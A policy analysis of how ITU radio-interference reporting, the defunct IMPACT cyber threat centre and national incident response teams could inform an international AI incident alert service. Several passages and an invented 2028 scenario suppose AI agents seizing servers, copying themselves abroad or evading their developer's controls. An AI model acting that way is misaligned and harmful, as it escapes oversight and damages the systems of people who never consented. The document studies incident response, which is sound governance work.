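The Bureau does more in the shortwave bands, where signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can arrive from another continent. A government that cannot find the source of interference and urgently needs help can ask the Bureau, which must immediately contact monitoring stations in other countries. The Bureau then combines their reports, tries to identify the source and sends its conclusions to both the affected government and the one it believes responsible. This is the closest the ITU comes to verifying an incident itself, and it relies on countries that have the instruments.

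### Safety services and deadlines

Some radio services protect lives, such as distress channels at sea and the frequencies that keep flights safe. Article 15 gives these transmissions "absolute international protection", and governments undertake to act immediately when they learn of interference with them. Instead of working through country A, the victim's government may go straight to the government with jurisdiction over the source, which must promptly investigate, fix the problem and respond "in a timely manner". The victim can report at the same time to any specialised international organisation for the service, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization for aviation.

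Article 15 sets no deadline in hours or days. Its strictest requirement is to act "immediately", and governments may disagree about what that means when the source of the interference is hard to find. An AI alert service would need at least one fixed deadline, perhaps 24 hours to acknowledge a report, so that everyone could see when a government had missed it.

### The Radio Regulations Board

The Board has 12 part-time members. Under Article 14 of the ITU Constitution, they serve as custodians of an international public trust, not as representatives of their countries. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects them by region, and their seats came up for election again at the conference in Doha in November 2026. The new members should be in place for the meeting provisionally set for 15–19 February 2027.

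The Board meets three times a year, for about a week, and a government that misses a meeting has to wait months for the next. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that Russia sent a document about interference with its satellites, dated 18 March 2026, five days before the meeting opened. Members postponed it because it was only in Russian and its subject was not on the agenda. They dealt with the complaint at their next meeting, which ended on 3 July, 107 days after the date on the document.

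Two letters from Iran arrived during the Board's March meeting. Members agreed that nothing justified an exception for late documents and deferred both. One complaint concerned damage to Iran's telecommunications, which Iran attributed to the United States and Israel, and the other concerned a satellite channel's broadcasts. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records that in July the Board found both outside its mandate.

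### Interference with European satellites

In 2024 several European governments complained to the ITU that somebody was disrupting their television and communication satellites. In one case, Russian propaganda replaced the programmes on a children's channel shown in the Netherlands. The Board concluded that the signals appeared to come from ground stations in the Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka areas, and asked Russia to stop.

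By March 2026 the interference had stopped for some countries but not others. Luxembourg had told the Bureau in January that the interference had ended, and France had reported none since March 2025. Sweden's case was still open because interference was affecting the Astra 4A satellite as late as 20 March.

Sweden and Russia had meanwhile each named a contact point. Sweden complained through Russia's General Radio Frequency Centre, got a prompt acknowledgement, and told the Bureau that the new channel worked well for raising the problem. Luxembourg also wanted Russia to name a contact, in case the interference returned. The Bureau tried to arrange a meeting but had not received a reply.

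Nobody outside Russia can be sure why the interference ended for Luxembourg and France. The Board's pressure may have helped. But operators can also protect a satellite by changing its settings or moving channels elsewhere, and whoever was sending the signals may have lost interest.

Russia has also used the system, complaining that deliberate interference from Ukrainian territory had affected its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules, and told the Bureau to invite Ukraine to investigate if the interference continued. The head of the Bureau's space services had warned members in March that a reply was unlikely because the two countries were at war.

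### Jamming of satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them and make a receiver calculate the wrong position (spoofing). In spring 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month because interference had prevented aircraft from landing there.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania brought a joint complaint to the Board's March 2026 meeting. Lithuania and Russia had already met separately about the interference. Lithuania complained again for the July session, reporting that jamming and spoofing were still frequent and that mobile networks near the Kaliningrad border were also affected. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports.

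The Board urged Russia to prevent any transmission that could affect navigation receivers in Lithuania. It told the Bureau to support a meeting between the governments, publish the new information online and report back at the session planned for 26–30 October. It also asked Lithuania for more details about the mobile network cases. Article 15 calls for prompt action when interference affects a safety service, but as of July 2026 the interference had not stopped.

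### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, connects customers through small dishes that are easy to smuggle. Iran has never licensed it. Iran's complaint is about the rule that a satellite operator needs a country's permission to serve customers there. The Board has pointed out that the complaint does not concern interference. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* traces the case back to March 2023.

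The complaint goes to governments because the ITU's rules bind states. Norway notified the satellite system to the ITU, so it is the main government responsible, and the United States is also involved. Iran asked both governments to have the unlicensed terminals switched off. It said it could not find all the terminals itself, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous.

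Norway replied that its operator could not practically check whether every terminal had been taken somewhere it was not allowed. The Board answered that Starlink had disabled terminals in other countries, and by November 2025 it could cite a recent case in which the company had located and disabled more than 2,500 in one area. Members reasoned that an operator able to find and switch off its terminals had to do so once a government reported them, even if that government could not say where each one was.

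Norway refused to impose this on its operator unless the rules explicitly required it, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway's actions did not comply with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments, the internationally recorded rights to use particular frequencies. Iran asked again for a suspension, and in July the Board gave the same answer. Neither Norway nor the United States had sent a response for that session, and the Board could record no progress in more than three years.

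Iran also has political reasons to complain, since its citizens use Starlink to bypass the government's internet shutdowns. In a letter published on 13 January 2026, Iran's ambassador in Geneva told the ITU Secretary-General that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink terminals during protests to coordinate sabotage. ASL19 (2026), a group that helps Iranians get past censorship, reviewed the letter as part of its work on misinformation.

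The missing licence was enough for the Board, so it did not have to decide who the protesters were. A government that wanted to keep a chatbot from its citizens could make a similar complaint to an AI alert service, calling the chatbot a danger to the public. The service would have to determine what harm the chatbot had done, which is harder than checking for a licence.

### What the figures count

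In March 2026 the Bureau told the Board that it had received 460 communications about interference or breaches of the rules in its latest reporting period. The Bureau considered the number of space cases normal, apart from the satellite navigation reports.

The figure is a poor measure of how much interference there is. It leaves out disputes that governments settle between themselves, while one case can generate many reports. Croatia has submitted some 11,700 over the years about Italian FM radio stations that disturb its own. A count of messages also doesn't show how many cases ended or how long that took. The Board asked the Bureau to highlight interference with safety services in its tables, which suggests that members had found it hard to pick out.

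An AI alert service could avoid this from the start by giving each incident one reference number, even if several governments report it, and recording when the first report arrived, when the accused party replied and when the harm stopped.

### What would carry over to AI

A common reporting form would be fairly easy to adapt for AI incidents. Appendix 10 starts with what the victim can observe and treats the source as something still to be identified. This also makes sense for a cyberattack by AI agents. An AI form would also need to record the behaviour that made someone suspect AI.

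Agreeing on a vocabulary for AI incidents would take longer. The Radio Regulations define harmful interference, a definition Jakhu refers to in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*. They also define two lesser grades, permissible and accepted interference. Engineers in Lithuania and Russia may disagree about who is sending a signal, but they mean the same thing by its frequency and strength. There are no equivalent units for how autonomously an AI agent acted or how close its developer came to losing control of it.

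Named contacts in each state would also work for AI alerts, once governments had chosen an office. Sweden's experience is encouraging because its contact in Russia answered quickly even when relations were very bad. But the contact could not stop the interference, or was not allowed to.

The rule that acknowledging a report is not an admission may be the most useful to copy. A government told that a company on its territory is running dangerous agents has good reason to say nothing until it knows more. If it can confirm receipt without accepting blame, the victim at least knows that somebody has read the message.

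The Starlink case offers another principle, that whoever can switch a system off should do so even if the victim cannot say exactly where it is running. An AI developer can often cut off a customer's account or stop a model on its own servers, but it has no such control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Governments would have to state the principle explicitly. Norway rejected the Board's reading because the text did not do so.

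### What an AI victim cannot measure

A country suffering interference can usually measure it itself and often find the source. When a ground dish aims at one satellite, a little of its signal also reaches a neighbouring one. Engineers can estimate the dish's location by comparing when the two copies arrive and how much the satellites' motion has shifted their frequencies.

They can also compare a signal with records of known stations. Under rules summarised in ITU training slides, governments must notify the ITU of a frequency in several cases, including when its use could cause harmful interference abroad. A deliberate jammer will not be in those records, but it will be in a place that some government controls.

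AI agents can work through rented servers in several countries, so an attack's IP address may reveal little about who is running them. As with the scans of the UNCTADstat site, the developer may be the only one able to confirm the link. Other incidents, such as a model evading its controls during an internal test, leave no trace outside the developer.

A system that waits for the victim to complain would miss these incidents. Article 15 requires a government that has information about a breach by one of its own stations to establish the facts and take the necessary action, but it does not require the government to warn other countries. For AI, developers would have to tell their governments, and governments would need a duty to pass the warning on.

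The harm from an AI incident can also continue after its source is switched off. Navigation receivers start working again when a jammer goes off the air, but switching off an AI agent does not recover the data it has stolen or delete a copy of a model that it has put on a server abroad. The ITU's slow procedure is bearable for interference that continues for months, because a solution in July still helps a country that complained in March, but an AI intrusion might be over within three days.

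### Reporting without penalties

The ITU cannot fine a government that ignores Article 15 or order a transmitter off the air. Each member keeps sovereign control over how it manages the radio spectrum. The Constitution also leaves states free to run their military radio installations, although these must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. An AI agreement would probably contain a similar exception for military systems, which might cover some of the most dangerous AI systems.

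Space Intel Report, a trade publication, has criticised how the Board handles evasive governments. Members cannot call an answer absurd, so they keep asking for clarification, which can take many months and may settle nothing.

Defenders of the system can point out that much interference is accidental. It comes from faulty equipment or a badly planned station, and the government responsible has no reason to protect the source. Governments also have a shared interest in cooperating, because every country both transmits and receives. A regulator that ignores its neighbours' complaints will find them less helpful when it has a complaint of its own. Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, reminded the Board in March that the Radio Regulations had already survived international conflicts.

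Reporting can also let a dispute end without embarrassing either side. The United Kingdom had complained about interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, 15,295 kHz. China monitored the frequency and reported hearing nothing but the BBC. The United Kingdom monitored it every day from 26 March 2026 and found no interference either. In July the Board thanked both governments for their cooperation, and nobody had to say whether China had been responsible.

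Publicity is the Board's strongest tool. In 2025 it decided to publish a web page about the Starlink case. Norway and the United States objected, evidently because they thought the page could do some damage, but it has not persuaded them to act.

The case of Italy's FM stations shows what a body with stronger powers can add. The stations have disturbed neighbouring countries for about 20 years, despite repeated appeals from the Board. After the European Commission opened proceedings against Italy over the interference, which could end in heavy fines, Italy promised binding rules and dropped a scheme that paid stations to give up their licences voluntarily. But France reported that Italy had suspended the two countries' talks on FM frequencies because of the proceedings, and in July the Board was still deeply disappointed by the lack of progress.

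Mutual interest would be a weaker motive for cooperation on AI than on radio. Every country has transmitters that can interfere with its neighbours' signals, but only a few have companies that build frontier AI. A state without such a company would mostly be the one complaining, and could offer little cooperation on AI incidents in return.

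## What became of the ITU's earlier cyber threat centre?

The ITU's cyber threat service, the closest precedent for an ITU alert service on AI, no longer exists. The ITU backed it from 2008, and an organisation in Malaysia, the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), ran it. It was supposed to watch for cyberattacks worldwide and help governments respond. Unlike radio interference reporting, which relies on governments dealing with one another, it was a central service.

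### A centre in Cyberjaya

Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, announced the project in May 2006 at a technology congress in Austin, Texas. According to Malaysiakini's *Cyberjaya*, he wanted a centre to provide an emergency response to attacks on economies and trading systems. The model was the US disease control agency in Atlanta, which helps handle outbreaks around the world.

Abdullah expected governments and companies to share the cost, but Malaysia paid first. It told the ITU Council that it had paid out a grant of US$13 million, according to the ITU's *High-Level Segment (HLS) of Council 2008* (2008). IMPACT was using more than half of the money to build its offices in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, which left less than US$6.5 million for everything else. Route Fifty's *Major cyberterrorism meeting scheduled* (2008) put the grant at US$30 million, but Malaysia's own figure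 is probably more reliable. IMPACT announced in 2009 that others had also pledged money, though it is unclear how much arrived.

The heads of the ITU and IMPACT signed a memorandum of understanding in Bangkok on 3 September 2008. IMPACT's headquarters became the "physical home" of the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, a framework for cooperation that the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had launched the year before. Member states may never have voted on the arrangement. The ITU later wrote to them about it, mentioning discussions at the 2008 Council but no decision.

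Touré and Abdullah attended the opening on 20 March 2009, two weeks before Abdullah left office. That month the organisation replaced "Cyber-Terrorism" in its name with "Cyber Threats". A further agreement in May 2011 made it the ITU's "executing arm" for cybersecurity, in the words of Newswire's *IMPACT AS ITU's Cybersecurity Executing Arm*.

### How the Global Response Centre was meant to work

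The ITU described the service to its members in a letter and technical note, *Deployment of Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2009). The main part of the service was the Global Response Centre, which had two tools.

The first was the Network Early Warning System (NEWS). It would combine data from dozens of public and private security feeds and display it as charts and maps, with a global threat level and advice on reducing the danger. Its partners included the security companies Symantec, Kaspersky, F-Secure and Trend Micro, and the SANS Institute, a US training organisation. Members could also upload suspicious files for analysis.

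The second was ESCAPE, the Electronically Secure Collaborative Application Platform for Experts. Governments would nominate specialists, who would join others from companies and universities in a secure online workspace. During an attack, a country could search its directory for the right people abroad and put together a response team.

Members could choose between two packages. The introductory one gave a country five ESCAPE accounts and asked it to nominate at least one member of an incident response team. The standard one gave it 100 accounts and asked for five people. Only the standard package included emergency alerts by email and telephone, and access to the centre's analysts. A country with the introductory package would have had to spot emergencies for itself on the NEWS display. An AI alert service should directly alert the countries with the smallest teams, because they are the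 least likely to have somebody watching a screen.

The technical note did not explain who would declare an emergency, or how serious an attack had to be before they did. The centre therefore had plans for receiving and distributing information, but no published rule for deciding when to issue a warning.

### What actually ran

Subramaniam (2010), the manager of the Global Response Centre, reported on its work to an ITU study group in April 2010. The Council received a later report in June 2013, which ITU (2013) summarised. The table combines the two accounts.

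| Service | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Early warning feed | The centre sent threat information to partner countries; the number of users is unknown |
| Expert platform | Part of the service in 2010; no known case of a crisis team formed through it |
| Help during incidents | Coordination for partner countries and a mission to Afghanistan, without details |
| Network of sensors | Pilot projects in 2010 |
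| Setting up national response teams | 41 countries assessed by June 2013; teams completed in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Montenegro and Zambia |
| Drills | 18 countries by June 2013, in South-East Asia, the Arab region, and eastern Europe and its neighbours |

The centre's best-documented work is training and advice, which helps countries prepare for attacks. There is much less evidence that it detected attacks or coordinated responses. Governments may still have used it for this, since a government under attack has good reason to keep quiet.

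Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though, because similar organisations published figures. In *Institutions for Cyber Security*, Choucri, Madnick and Koepke (2017) catalogued the main organisations in the field and rated how much public data each provided. They rated the Asia-Pacific group of response teams "high" but entered "N/A" for IMPACT. They also listed IMPACT as a "real-time early warning system", although elsewhere in the paper they wrote that cyberspace had no early warning system. They probably copied IMPACT's stated role into the list without being able to check whether the system worked.

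### The Flame warning

One alert did become public. In 2012 the ITU learned that malicious software was deleting data from computers in the Middle East. In GBH's *Flame Virus Fuels Political Heat Over Cyber Threats* (2012), Marco Obiso, the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, said the ITU had asked Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, to investigate.

Kaspersky's researchers were looking for a program they called Wiper. They did not find it, but they found Flame, a large spying program that stole files and screenshots and recorded conversations. Kaspersky (2012) reported that Flame had been active since March 2010 and that no security software had detected it. A feed that relied on security companies' data could not have shown it. The researchers found it by investigating something odd, so an AI alert service would need both a feed of known incidents and staff who could request that kind of investigation.

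Kaspersky announced the discovery of Flame on 29 May 2012 and said the ITU would alert governments through the IMPACT network, which then had 142 countries. The same day, Obiso told Reuters that the ITU was planning a confidential warning to its members, which he called "the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out" (*UN agency plans major warning on Flame virus risk*, 2012). The warning would describe Flame as an espionage tool that attackers could also use against critical infrastructure.

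Governments could therefore read about Flame in the press before the ITU's warning reached them. The warning may still have contained useful technical details, but it was no longer early. Confidentiality would have achieved little in any case. Suspicion immediately fell on the United States and Israel, which are both ITU members, as is Iran, the apparent target. A notice to every member would have reached the suspected attackers as well as the victim. An AI alert service would have the same problem whenever a government was behind the attack.

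It is unclear who approved the warning, though Obiso and Touré spoke about it publicly and Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, personally signed on to it. It is also not known how many governments received it or what they did next.

Some experts criticised the alert. Jeffrey Carr, the author of a book on cyber warfare, called Kaspersky's analysis "overblown" and thought the alert might be politically motivated. Sceptics pointed out that the ITU had never issued a similar alert and had not drawn attention to threats from Russia or China. Obiso replied that the ITU was "not interested in geopolitics" and that Kaspersky's nationality had nothing to do with the alert.

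Carr questioned Flame's importance but not its existence, and the threat was real. *U.N. Warns Member Countries of 'Flame' Cyber-Spying Malware* (Prince, 2012) reported that Iran's national response team had issued its own alert. On 3 June Microsoft released an emergency update because Flame's makers had forged one of its certificates to make their code look genuine.

The ITU could have avoided much of the suspicion by asking a second laboratory, in a country with different allies, to check the findings before it issued the warning. Its other partners included Symantec in the United States and F-Secure in Finland. A second opinion might have taken a few days, an acceptable delay for a program that had been spying for two years. A few days would be too long in a fast AI emergency, so the service would need two laboratories already on call.

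### How the partnership ended

The ITU's cybersecurity work was moving away from threat response by 2014. At that year's Plenipotentiary Conference in Busan, South Korea, members decided that the ITU should keep focusing its cybersecurity work on capacity building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and institutions, according to Access Now's *Plenipot2014 Brief* (2014). The decision continued existing policy and did not expand the Global Response Centre's role.

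According to a disclaimer on the ITU's *Global Partnership* web page, the ITU and IMPACT stopped joint activities in 2016, once the remaining projects were complete. At the beginning of 2018, IMPACT told the ITU that it had formally dissolved, which terminated the 2008 memorandum and the later cooperation agreement with immediate effect.

The ITU gives no reason. IMPACT may have run out of money, or members may have found the service less useful than they had hoped, but the evidence is too thin to decide between these explanations. A change of government in Malaysia cannot be the cause, because the ruling coalition did not lose power until May 2018.

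Few people seem to have noticed that the joint activities ended. Choucri and colleagues updated their catalogue in April 2017, after the end, and still listed IMPACT as a working threat centre sponsored by the ITU. Pytlak (2024), in *The International Telecommunications Union (ITU) and Cyber Accountability*, reviews the ITU's cybersecurity work without mentioning IMPACT. The help with national response teams survives, along with an index of countries' cybersecurity commitments, but she describes nothing like the early warning feed or the expert platform.

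### One host country and a few companies

Malaysia provided the building and the first grant, and its prime minister was to chair IMPACT's advisory board from 2008 to 2011. Countries with the introductory package also depended on hardware and software hosted there. Malaysia's support got the centre running less than three years after Abdullah announced it, which is fast for the ITU.

IMPACT, which ran the centre, was a separate non-profit organisation, so the ITU's members could not keep it open by passing a resolution. They lost access to the centre when IMPACT dissolved. If the ITU ran an AI alert desk in its own secretariat, members would at least control whether it closed. If donations paid for the desk, several governments could each commit funding for four years at a time.

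The centre relied just as heavily on companies. According to IMPACT's *Overview* (2009), its advisory board included the heads of Symantec, Kaspersky and Trend Micro and the chief research officer of F-Secure. Kaspersky and F-Secure had promised technical help with the early warning system. These companies sold protection against the threats the centre tracked, so they had a commercial interest in which threats received attention.

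Kaspersky supplied data to the centre, investigated Flame, announced the discovery and was a partner of the ITU's Telecom World event that October, according to Global Security Mag's *ITU calls for global collaboration to tackle cybersecurity threats*. These roles do not mean that its findings were wrong, but they gave critics an easy argument, and the ITU had no published analysis of its own to answer them with.

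AI developers would have less incentive to report incidents than security companies have to report malware. A security company that exposes somebody else's malware gains publicity and perhaps customers, while an AI developer that reports an incident is often exposing a failure of its own product.

### Networks that already existed

IMPACT also entered a crowded field. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which response teams share information, dates from 1989 and now has more than 800 members. The catalogue by Choucri and colleagues includes regional groups of response teams in Europe and Asia, a US-based centre that coordinated national teams, and a 24-hour hotline for police. They found that organisations in the field often had unclear mandates or overlapped.

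Members of the ITU Council noticed the overlap, and in June 2013 several asked how IMPACT related to other bodies, including FIRST. Brahima Sanou, then director of the ITU's development bureau, answered that the relationship was complementary. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, now the Secretary-General, had presented the report under discussion.

Sanou had a point. IMPACT's assessments met a need in countries without a response team, which had nobody to send to FIRST. Countries with experienced teams had less to gain, because their staff already knew whom to call abroad. By 2014 the ITU was developing its own partnership with FIRST, so the directory of experts on IMPACT's platform duplicated contacts that the ITU could reach another way.

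An AI alert service could run into the same problem. Officials who already trust a group of colleagues will call that group first in an emergency and fill in the ITU's form later, if at all. The ITU would do better to connect the existing groups and find contacts for the countries those groups don't reach.

### Joining and taking part

IMPACT's membership figures depended on what counted as membership. When it signed the agreement with the ITU in 2008, it claimed to have given "full-fledged membership" to 191 countries at once. In April 2010, Subramaniam showed one slide with 191 partner countries and another with 37 confirmed ones.

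Confirmed membership then grew quickly, to 145 countries by June 2013 and eventually 149 on an undated ITU list. Joining was easy, since an ITU brochure offered the centre's threat information for free, but members did not necessarily use the service much. Dark Reading's *National Cybersecurity Agencies Most Effective Against Cyber Attacks* carried IMPACT's statement that its 37 partners at the time used "some or all" of its services, so a country that had sent one official on a course might have counted. In 2013, four years after the centre opened, only 18 countries had taken part in its drills.

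The list of 149 includes China, India, Iran and Israel, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia. Seven of the 11 countries that Route Fifty named among those invited to IMPACT's first summit in 2008 never appeared on the list.

The countries that stayed out include the home countries of all the centre's main corporate partners: the United States (Symantec and Microsoft), Russia (Kaspersky), Japan (Trend Micro) and Finland (F-Secure). Some of these governments distrusted the ITU's role in security, and most had capable teams of their own, so it is hard to say which reason mattered more.

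The absence of these governments would matter more for AI alerts than for cyber threats. A security company can share malware data without asking its government, but an AI developer may refuse to hand over its logs unless a government with authority over it requires it to. If the United States stayed out of an AI alert service as it stayed out of IMPACT, the ITU would have no official contact in OpenAI's home country.

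Governments could also measure participation better than IMPACT did. The ITU could send each contact point an unannounced test message every few months and publish which ones replied within an hour. A country that missed several tests in a row would be removed from the list of participants until it named a contact who replied.

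## Could national computer incident response teams pass on AI alerts?

The ITU's threat centre has closed, but the ITU still helps governments set up national computer incident response teams (CIRTs), the offices that handle cyberattacks. Most countries now have one. These teams already warn one another about attacks, so they could pass on AI alerts the same way.

### What a CIRT does

A national CIRT takes reports of cyberattacks, works out what happened, helps victims recover and publishes warnings. Some countries call theirs a CSIRT or a CERT. The national team is also the contact point for foreign teams. If one team traces an attack to a rented server abroad, it writes to the team in that country, which asks the hosting company to cut the server off and then reports back. Teams send routine warnings by email, mailing list or automatic feed. For urgent ones, staff phone people they know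 on other teams.

No national team can give orders to another, and many have limited powers at home. Palacios (2025), in a presentation, describes their authority as "not absolute". A team may report to a ministry, the telecommunications regulator or the armed forces. Colombia's reports to the defence ministry, while Chile's belongs to a national cybersecurity agency. Palacios argues that a team needs formal recognition and a clear mandate, and that it gets better results the higher it sits in government.

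### What the ITU does for national teams

The ITU's cybersecurity work rests mainly on *Resolution 130*, which the Plenipotentiary Conference revised in 2022. Resolution 69 of the development conference and Resolution 58 of the standardization assembly deal directly with computer incident response teams. Resolution 58 (ITU, 2024) promises support for creating and improving national teams "where support is requested", on the grounds that working teams in developing countries will let those countries take a bigger part in global emergency response. People proposing AI alerts could cite this reasoning, although the resolution is about cybersecurity.

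The ITU first assesses whether a country is ready for a team. It then designs the team, including its tools, procedures and training plan, and helps launch it. Some teams get further support later. By March 2026, the ITU had completed more than 85 assessments, set up 24 teams and strengthened six, with at least five more projects under way, according to its presentation *Cybersecurity for Digital Development* (2026).

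Most assessments therefore did not lead to a team built by the ITU, though some countries found help elsewhere or did the work themselves. Bhutan's team recalls in NRD Cyber Security's *National CSIRT in a small country* that the ITU assessed the country in 2013. The team is not on the ITU's list of those it established.

Poorer countries also get tools and training through the Cyber for Good project, which has supported 34 of the 45 least developed countries and is helping six small island states. Nine ITU members have contributed goods and services worth US$4.35 million over three years, or about US$36,000 per country per year. The help doesn't include money for the salaries of people who would answer an alert at night.

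### How many countries have a team

The latest edition of the ITU's index of national cybersecurity measures, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, counts 139 countries with a national computer incident response team and 55 without. Low-income countries are the least likely to have one, at 46%, compared with 89% of high-income countries.

The ITU's other figures differ. According to the ITU, its Secretary-General told the Council in March 2026 that the number of national teams had risen from 109 in 2020 to 132 by 2024. An undated ITU web page, *National CIRT*, gives 143. The ITU may have used different cut-off dates or treated unfinished teams differently. By any of these counts, at least 50 countries have no team to receive an alert.

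The index also gives little information about how good a team is, because the ITU checks only whether a measure is in place, partly in place or missing, and states that it does not measure quality. A three-person team that works only office hours counts the same as one with a night shift. The ITU could add a question about night cover, but it may be too late for the next edition, because the guidelines for countries in ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) date from January 2026.

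### Practice attacks

The ITU also runs exercises called CyberDrills. It has held more than 60 since 2012, and over 160 countries have taken part in at least one. The ten held in 2024 drew more than 1,500 professionals from 146 countries, according to the ITU's *Year in review 2024*.

ITU's *CyberDrills* describes a full regional drill as lasting five days, with two days of workshops, one day of conference and two days in which teams use an online platform to investigate simulated attacks. In 2026 the ITU scheduled regional drills in Ecuador, Zimbabwe, Papua New Guinea and North Macedonia, but cancelled the global drill.

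An AI scenario would fit easily into those last two days, and teams could practise on a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. The conversations at the drills are probably as useful as the practice, since an officer is more likely to ring a colleague abroad after spending a week with them. But participants know the date and set aside the time, so a drill cannot show whether anybody at home would answer an unexpected message at three in the morning.

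### The networks teams already use

Teams share information through several networks, and the ITU runs none of them.

| Network | Who runs it | Countries taking part | What the ITU adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams | Its member teams, through a board they elect | 98, counting a European forum of teams called TF-CSIRT | Helps new teams prepare to join |
| Regional groups, such as APCERT in Asia and the Pacific and AfricaCERT | Member teams or regional organisations | 83 or 115: the ITU's index gives both figures | Joint drills |
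| UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents | The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | More than 100 | Could help countries choose and train their technical contact |

The UN directory opened in May 2024, after governments agreed on it in a General Assembly working group. Each country can voluntarily name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, so that officials can reach each other before a cyber incident becomes a political crisis. The UN periodically sends test messages, known as pings, to check that the contact details still work, and in 2025 it ran a simulation exercise for the contacts.

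The directory comes closest to what a government-to-government AI alert would need, because it includes contacts in both technical offices and foreign ministries. The diplomatic contacts could also handle the awkward question of whether another state was behind an attack. But the directory is only a contact list, and nobody at the UN watches for incidents or decides when to warn everyone on it. Ping tests check that the addresses work, but not whether the people who receive the messages could assess one about an AI model.

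Joining a network does not guarantee cooperation either. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces many failures to share information to how states set up, equipped and maintained their teams. *CSIRTs in Low Income Countries*, from the GFCE, a forum that coordinates cyber assistance, finds that resources and capabilities vary a good deal between national teams.

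The ITU could be most useful to the countries that these networks miss. If 98 countries belong to FIRST or the European forum and six are joining, about 90 are outside both. Some of these belong to a regional group, and others have no team at all. In nearly all of them, the ITU can call a telecommunications ministry or regulator.

### One alert, two countries

The invented Norland alert of March 2028 reported that suspected AI agents had seized servers running a program called NetManage. Suppose that Norland's cyber agency sent the alert to other national teams at 02:40 UTC, that the ITU forwarded it too, and that two more invented countries received it.

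Ostrand's team is thirty years old, belongs to FIRST and always has somebody on duty. At 03:40 local time, the duty officer gets the message straight from Norland, before the ITU's copy arrives. She rings Norland on a stored number to check that the message is real, looks up which mobile operators use NetManage and wakes their engineers, who disconnect the servers by 04:30. She needs no knowledge of AI, because the instruction would be the same if the intruders were human.

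Ostrand's difficulties begin at 06:10 UTC, when Norland names the model and its developer, Larkspur AI. The officer wants to know whether other customers' agents are attacking Ostrand. Only Larkspur, which is based in a third country, can tell her. That country's team can pass on her question but may have no power to make the company answer. She also has nobody who can say whether the agents are likely to change tactics once Larkspur cuts them off, or whether they have copied themselves elsewhere.

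Kestria's team opened in 2026 with the ITU's help. It has six people, keeps office hours and sits inside the telecommunications regulator. The message arrives through the ITU at 04:40 local time, and nobody reads it until eight. Six people could just about staff one position around the clock, but that would leave nobody for the team's other work.

The first officer to arrive reads the alert and, ten minutes later, Norland's update. Because the team works for the regulator, it knows the mobile operators and has their numbers. But one engineer wants a written order before he disconnects anything, and only the regulator's director can sign it. The servers go offline at ten, more than five hours after Norland sent its warning. The regulator has no authority over the power company, which also uses NetManage, so the team can only advise it.

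Kestria could fix much of this without hiring an AI specialist. The director could authorise the duty officer in advance to order a disconnection, and staff could take turns carrying a phone that rings when the ITU or another team marks an alert as urgent. Staff would still struggle to reach smaller users of the program, because many websites do not publish a security contact in a standard place. According to the ITU's index, fewer than 0.7% of sites use security.txt, a file made for that purpose.

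### When the harm is not a cyberattack

Suppose instead that Larkspur discovers that its model gave a customer workable advice on making a pathogen. A CIRT would have no server to disconnect and no malicious file to look for, so it could only pass the warning to the health ministry and the police.

Ostrand's officer has both numbers on her list. Kestria's team may never have spoken to the health ministry, although somebody there should be reachable at any hour, because the International Health Regulations require each state to have a focal point that the WHO can contact at all times. The cheapest improvement would be for every national team to keep the number of its country's health focal point, and for the two offices to test the link once a year.

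For a warning about a pathogen, though, the developer's government would do better to tell the WHO directly. Going through a CIRT would delay the warning and expose dangerous information to more people. Bypassing the CIRT could also make sense for threats to military systems, except in countries like Colombia, where the team already reports to the defence ministry.

Some sectors, such as banking or hospitals, have their own teams, which know their industry better than a national team does. These teams are less common than national ones, and low-income countries and small islands are the least likely to have them.

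### Who handles AI incidents now

Some governments have begun to add AI to the work of their response teams, mostly where it overlaps with cybersecurity. In January 2025 the US cyber agency, CISA, published a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI-related cyber incidents. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, and asked CISA to revise its incident response playbooks to account for AI systems. Carnegie Mellon University has run a response team for AI security since 2023.

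These measures mainly cover attacks that target or use AI systems. They do not clearly make anyone responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control without breaking into anything. Under the EU's AI Act, companies report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, or to the European Commission's AI Office if they develop the most capable general-purpose models. A national CIRT might therefore learn of an AI emergency second-hand.

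AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have the expertise that response teams lack, but their main work is testing and research. Their international network, founded in November 2024, developed separately from the response teams. Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders, and it also has a national response team that the ITU set up and later strengthened. It would be a sensible place to try linking institutes with response teams, perhaps by giving its team a contact at a partner institute to call when it suspects that an attacker is an AI agent.

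### The argument over a larger role

The Internet Society supports ITU help with cybersecurity skills and institutions, as long as it is limited to technical assistance and doesn't duplicate other UN processes or the technical community's own work. But it opposes making cybersecurity a thematic priority in the ITU's strategic plan or giving the ITU a bigger mandate in cybersecurity discussions across the UN.

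The objection about duplication is strong where FIRST and the UN directory already work. Alerts from an ITU desk to Ostrand would mostly repeat what the duty officer already knew. The objection is much weaker for Kestria, which would otherwise have heard nothing. An AI scenario in a drill, or a list of night telephone numbers for new teams, could pass as technical assistance, but a desk in Geneva that chose which AI alerts to send would be harder to describe that way.

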